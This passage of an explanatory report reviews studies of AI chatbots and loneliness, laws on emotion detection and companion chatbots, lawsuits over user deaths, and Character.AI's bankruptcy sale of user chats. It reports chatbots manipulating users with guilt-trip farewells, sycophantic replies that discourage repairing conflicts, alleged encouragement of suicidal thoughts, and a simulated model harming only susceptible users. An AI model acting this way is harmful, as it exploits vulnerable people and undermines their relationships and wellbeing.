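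Cheng and colleagues asked people only what they intended to do, so some of those who felt less willing to apologise at the time may still have done so when they next saw the person. A few of them may have been right not to apologise, because strangers on Reddit had judged only the invented conflicts.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

AI assistants can displace human contact even when people don't treat them as friends. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, for example, may be doing so instead of calling their mother. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

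About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. The trial therefore provides better evidence about displacement than about losing emotional support.

Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of loneliness to about the 46th percentile. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their time spent working and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

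People's own descriptions suggest that the change was gradual and far from universal. In 42% of written responses, they reported little or no difference in their social interactions. About 19% described seeking more contact with others, and 8% mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Others said they were less distracted, so part of the benefit may have come from spending less time on a screen.

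People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more, but how many minutes they used it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years. If so, studies that give new users a chatbot for a few weeks may underestimate displacement.

Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, which is surprising because people could use AI again by then. Those who had given it up for longer said they were using it less, but ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Perhaps they had rebuilt some habits with friends that lasted after they could use AI again.

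The trial also has weaknesses that could have produced an effect this small:

- Everyone knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, and some may have expected to benefit.
- About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this, but they can't be sure the people who left were similar in other ways.
- Participants had to be willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. People who couldn't imagine a week without it, perhaps including the most emotionally dependent, are probably missing.

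### Do companions cause loneliness or attract lonely people?

The longest studies follow people who chose to use companions, which makes cause and effect much harder to separate. One problem is selection. Suppose a companion lowered every user's loneliness by 5 points, but the people who downloaded it were already 15 points lonelier than everyone else. A survey would still find users 10 points lonelier, even though the app had helped all of them. A related problem is that people may talk to a chatbot more because they already feel worse. This reverse causation also affected the trial by Fang and colleagues.

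Both problems affect *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them shared their chats. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

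People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, and the difference was larger among those who used it intensively or disclosed more personal matters. Confiding in another person, by contrast, usually goes with closeness and better wellbeing. Emotional distress came up in 61% of the highly personal conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18%, which suggests that people often disclosed more because they were already in trouble. The survey can't show whether talking about it helped. The link with disclosure wasn't significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead of their stated reason for using the app.

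*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), claims more than this evidence supports. It reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but a one-time survey can't show that anyone's feelings changed. The article also links intense use among people with small social networks to poor wellbeing. In the paper, intense use of any kind was associated with higher wellbeing on average, and this link was stronger for people with small networks. Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. The result is equally consistent with chatbots helping isolated people a little, or with happier people enjoying the app more.

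*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study by mostly the same team, examined whether app use precedes changes in wellbeing. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and disclose more a year later. But early use did not directly predict later wellbeing after the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and later use.

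They did find small indirect links. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The size of this path is the product of its two steps:

indirect link = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

An increase of one standard deviation in how intensively people used chatbots went with a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing through reduced contact with people. The effect would be tiny even if it were entirely causal. It may not be, because the same survey measured chatbot use, contact with people and final wellbeing, and something else, such as losing a job, could have affected all three.

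The 63% who did not return create a further selection problem, because heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning and used it to correct their results, but this can't account for differences they didn't measure. Most of the missing people had left the website the researchers recruited them from, which is less worrying than if they had quit because of the chatbot.

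*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, which followed adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness predicted more use of chatbots for companionship, and this use predicted more loneliness later. One of the study's researchers, Dunigan Folk, told 404 Media that the pattern suggested a feedback loop but cautioned against calling it a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be changing both their loneliness and their chatbot use.

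### Who gains and who loses

The table compares the main experiments. Effects are easier to compare in standard deviations (SD) than as scores from different questionnaires, but the experiments still measured different things at different times.

| Source | People | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 314 adults | 7 days | Before and after each chat | Loneliness 0.20 SD lower just after chatting |
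| Li and colleagues | 296 new students | 14 days | Chatbot, human peer or journal | Only texting a peer reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults | 21 days | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Social satisfaction 0.20 SD lower with sycophantic version |
| Cheng and colleagues | 800 adults | One chat | Sycophantic chatbot or not | Willingness to repair a conflict 0.49 points lower out of 7 |
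| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 14 days | No AI for 14 days or one | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower after 14 days |

A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening and still make someone slightly lonelier over a month if it replaces phone calls with friends. The immediate relief is larger than the effect of giving up AI, but the person has to return to the chatbot every day to get it. Friends can also provide relief, and they may get in touch again the next week.

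AI assistants are most likely to help people who want to talk when nobody is available, such as a night-shift worker on a break or someone newly arrived in a country. For them, chatting with an AI replaces little human contact. People with friends and colleagues they could ask have more to lose, especially if they have relied on AI for years. A chatbot that always agrees may also leave anyone in the middle of an argument worse off, however many friends they have.

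The effects on severely lonely people are much less clear. None of the trials in the table recruited people because they were lonely, and average loneliness before the chats in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments was mostly between 30 and 45 out of 100. Surveys do reach more isolated people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed data on 467 people who used AI socially and found that those with closer bonds to it felt much more cared for and connected, but their general loneliness differed only slightly. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* survey, people with few close friends were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but this companionship did not make up for the lower wellbeing associated with having few friends.

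## Laws on emotion detection and companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with emotion detection and companion chatbots separately. The European Union restricts some ways of inferring feelings and bans the most harmful kinds of manipulation. American states have concentrated on preventing suicide, protecting children and ensuring users are told they are talking to a machine.

### Emotion detection at work and in education

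The EU's AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The Act's preamble cites both the power that employers and schools have over the people they would monitor and doubts about the technology's reliability. Guidelines that the European Commission published that month cite the review in which Barrett and colleagues disputed that faces reveal emotions.

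The Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which here means measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, gestures or typing rhythm. The ban does not cover inferring emotions from the content of written text. Suppose the employee who lost the promotion types the resignation message to an assistant that the employer provides. Under this ban, the assistant may infer anger from the words "again" and "tonight", but not from the employee's typing rhythm.

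The ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission limits it to such data to match the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system". Its guidelines don't bind the courts, which could read the ban more broadly. For now, the ban doesn't cover written messages, the evidence that assistants use most. An employer that analysed a year of someone's chat messages could learn far more about their feelings than one that used a camera to classify facial expressions.

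| Use | Position under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger from their voices | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger from their voices | Allowed, but high-risk |
| A person chooses a language app that recognises emotions | Allowed, but high-risk |
| A school requires its students to use the same app | Banned |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in job interviews | Banned |
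| A system infers emotions from text alone | Outside the ban |

The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of certified medical devices but not general monitoring of wellbeing, so an employer can't analyse voices to look for burnout or depression. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, such as severe stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but not theft or fraud. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so a system that warns drowsy drivers needs no exception.

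Some cases remain unclear. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, raises the question of whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. It also describes software that detects from someone's face on video calls that they intend to resign, which is close to the employee's situation. The definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as covering both. This is sensible because software that infers an intention to resign from a face will probably rely on much the same signs as software that infers unhappiness.

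Data protection law covers some emotion detection that the ban doesn't. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so the case didn't depend on whether a voice is biometric. The same law applies to text, and an employer would need a good justification for analysing workers' messages to detect their moods.

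### Duties to inform people and the 2026 delay

Outside work and education, the AI Act generally allows emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk. An organisation using such a system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. Companies must also design chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. These transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's guide to the Digital Omnibus.

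The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy standards. These duties now start on December 2, 2027 for emotion recognition, a date that AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists for the whole category.

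The delay matters because emotion detectors are often wrong. In the *VocalAffectBench* tests, even the best system identified the emotion in fewer than half of the clips. Until the end of 2027, a company in the EU can sell a voice companion with a detector that inaccurate, as long as the company tells users that the system is inferring their emotions. Users can then avoid the system, but they can't judge from the notice how often it will misread them.

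### When a guilt trip breaks the law

The AI Act also bans manipulation that meets four conditions, whether or not it involves biometric data. A companion app in the EU that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" would break this rule only if all four were met.

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system. The app clearly meets this condition.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A guilt trip could qualify even if nobody planned it. The Commission's guidelines include systems that learn manipulation from their training data or from human feedback, and techniques that people notice but struggle to resist.
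3. The technique materially distorts behaviour. It must appreciably reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, replies like this one kept people for 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. A regulator would probably see that as a minor influence.
4. The distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Half a minute of lost time isn't significant harm.

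A single clingy goodbye is therefore probably legal under this ban, but a pattern of them might not be, because the Commission recognises in its guidelines that psychological harm can build up over time. It illustrates the kind of harm the ban covers with a companion app that uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make people dependent, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. Its second example, a companion app that uses similar features to make itself more appealing and hold people's attention, falls outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

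The two apps differ mostly in their effects, which are hard for a regulator to establish. A four-week trial found that friendlier models increased attachment but had no measurable effect on average psychosocial health. An average can hide serious harm to a few people, but the guidelines let regulators consider specific individuals when manipulation is personalised. That would help in a case like the one Williams and colleagues simulated, where a model behaved badly only with the 2% of users who were susceptible.

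A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a humanlike system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it. Loneliness alone doesn't count as a vulnerability under this ban because anyone can experience it. A lonely adult would have to rely on the first ban.

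Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission argues that penalties this severe are a reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

Consumer law may be more useful against ordinary guilt trips. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. Regulators need only show that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to affect an average consumer's commercial decision. A companion chatbot that begs someone not to cancel a paid subscription is an obvious candidate for enforcement. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns and addictive design. Such a law could ban messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, which would be simpler than proving how they affected each user.

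### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, is one of the first American laws written for companion chatbots. Under the text reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the procedure. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

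The law also defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for customer service and some other limited uses. This could include ChatGPT, even though OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose assistant. A broad definition is sensible because more people seek emotional support from general-purpose assistants than from companion apps.

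An earlier version of SB 243, described in a July 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, would have limited unpredictable rewards, which can encourage compulsive use, and features that encourage people to use a chatbot more. It would also have required reminders every three hours for all users, not only minors. Legislators removed the limits on rewards and engagement before passing the bill, so the final law does little to stop a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult to stay.

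New York's companion law took effect earlier, in November 2025. It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also tell every user that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Washington followed in 2026 with HB 2225, which restricts manipulative techniques for prolonging an emotional relationship with a minor and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It comes much closer to covering the tactics in the Harvard audit than either of the older laws.

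China's internet regulator proposed more intrusive rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when either became extreme. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user said clearly that they intended to kill themselves. Services offering emotional companionship would also have to provide an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. This last rule seems to apply directly to the coercive farewells.

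| Rule | Disclosure that it is AI | Reminders | Suicidal statements | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unless obvious | None | No specific duty | Ban on harmful exploitation of age |
| California SB 243 | If an adult could be misled; always for known minors | Break every 3 hours for known minors | Refer to a crisis service | Limits on sexual content |
| New York's law | All users | Not human, every 3 hours | Detect and refer | Same duties as for adults |
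| China's 2025 draft | All users | Pause after 2 hours | Human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Special mode and guardian's consent |

US senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages and remind users every 30 minutes that they are talking to an AI. Age checks would protect children missed by rules that apply only when a company knows a user is a minor, but they would also require adults to identify themselves before discussing very private matters.

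The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they profit from engagement and how they test for harm to children. As a study, the inquiry can't impose penalties by itself, but it could obtain the companies' internal evidence about manipulative replies, which outside researchers lack.

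### Laws that require companies to detect distress

Companies have to look for suicidal statements in order to respond to them, so laws that protect users in a crisis also require companies to process users' feelings. SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods but gives no guidance on which methods qualify, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

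From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The reports can't include users' personal information, which is a good protection, but the totals will be hard to interpret. In the earlier example of a million messages, a sensitive detector raised 10,445 flags and a stricter one raised 500. If every flag led to a referral, a company that switched to the stricter detector would report 95% fewer referrals even if its users were just as distressed.

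Detecting dependence requires more data than detecting a suicidal statement, which can appear in a single message. Dependence develops over weeks and shows in how often someone returns and what they give up to do so. A provider that followed China's draft would probably need a long record of each user's behaviour and emotions. It could use that record to suggest breaks or to identify the users least likely to leave.

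In Europe, the duty to protect people can also conflict with the ban on emotion recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that detecting suicidal intentions at work or in education could fall under the ban. A university that analysed students' voices for this purpose would have to rely on the medical or safety exception and show that nothing less intrusive would work. A system that checked only what students typed would fall outside the ban but would still be subject to data protection law.

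Companies can better protect users' privacy by storing less data about them. To meet SB 243's referral and reporting duties, a service could label a statement as suicidal, show a helpline, count the referral and then delete the label. Those duties don't require a permanent risk score for each user.

### Do disclosures and reminders work?

Most users will never see a three-hour reminder. Even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than half an hour a day. Someone who spends two hours with a companion every night could become very dependent without seeing a reminder. A limit based on total weekly use would be more likely to reach that person.

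Disclosure can change how people feel if they were unsure what they were talking to. Yin and her co-authors found that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. But most users of companion apps already know they are talking to AI, and they can still become attached to a companion or even be frightened by its threats.

Research on online gambling provides some indirect evidence about the effect of reminders. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (2015), Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. A plain message led only 0.67% of players to stop, while a version that also compared them with other players and addressed common mistaken beliefs about gambling led 1.39% to stop.

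A chatbot's suggestion to call a friend might work better than a slot machine's suggestion to stop gambling, but it could also backfire. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who research companion apps, have argued that frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't human could distress isolated users by emphasising that nobody is there. Lawmakers could settle much of this by requiring companies to test different reminders and publish what users did next, since counting the reminders displayed would only show that a company had obeyed the law.

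### Lawsuits over deaths and psychological harm

The first prominent lawsuit against Character.AI concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense relationship with one of its characters. His mother alleged that the platform had sexually and emotionally abused him and caused his death. Other families sued too. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount.

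Before that settlement, in May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. Her ruling didn't establish what caused the death, and because of the settlement, no jury will decide that question in the Setzer case.

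Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over other psychological harm. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI has admitted overriding testers who felt that something was off about the April 2025 update. This supports part of the accusation but doesn't show that the update harmed any particular person. To win, the plaintiffs have to connect a design choice to an individual's decline, often when that person was already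 struggling.

Repeated referrals to a helpline are also a weaker defence than they may seem, because an assistant can give the right phone number 100 times and still respond badly in the rest of the conversation. A court would need to look at the whole exchange, much as Anthropic does in its longer tests, instead of counting the referrals.

### What happens to the chats when a company fails

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It planned to sell all or nearly all of its assets, including users' conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) counts more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Some of the chats were with characters posing as therapists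 or doctors, and some covered self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts.

The records for sale also included internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The scores may have begun as a safety measure. If the passed-over employee had told a "therapist" character about a bad week, a buyer could receive the conversation and perhaps a score for how worrying it was.

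Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed terms of Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, which didn't require the buyer to follow the company's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and allowed the buyer to resell user records. Character.AI had told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but argued that the same policy permitted such a transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a news summary by anoni.net. A policy can technically include that promise and still allow the transfer, but few people who read the promise would expect their chats to be auctioned.

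The judge at first encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on such sales, but did not require one. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the court had appointed one by early December. The judge had also made Character.AI identify the backer of its lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which was one day old when Character.AI chose it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

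Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business. Character.AI valued the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million bid for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court still has to approve the sales. A hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete the sales around December 31.

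Character.AI says this isn't a sale to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will keep running the platform and users will keep their characters and chat histories. This benefits people who would grieve if their companion disappeared. The terms also exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, which addresses one of the states' strongest objections. But the exclusion may miss teenagers who registered as adults and chats that current adult users wrote as children.

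For adults, the announcement includes a commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" but no specific limit on resale or reuse. The court could add conditions, such as a right to delete chats before the transfer and a ban on selling them separately. These conditions would probably be affordable, because the $32 million price works out at about $1.70 per US account once minors' accounts are excluded, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models.
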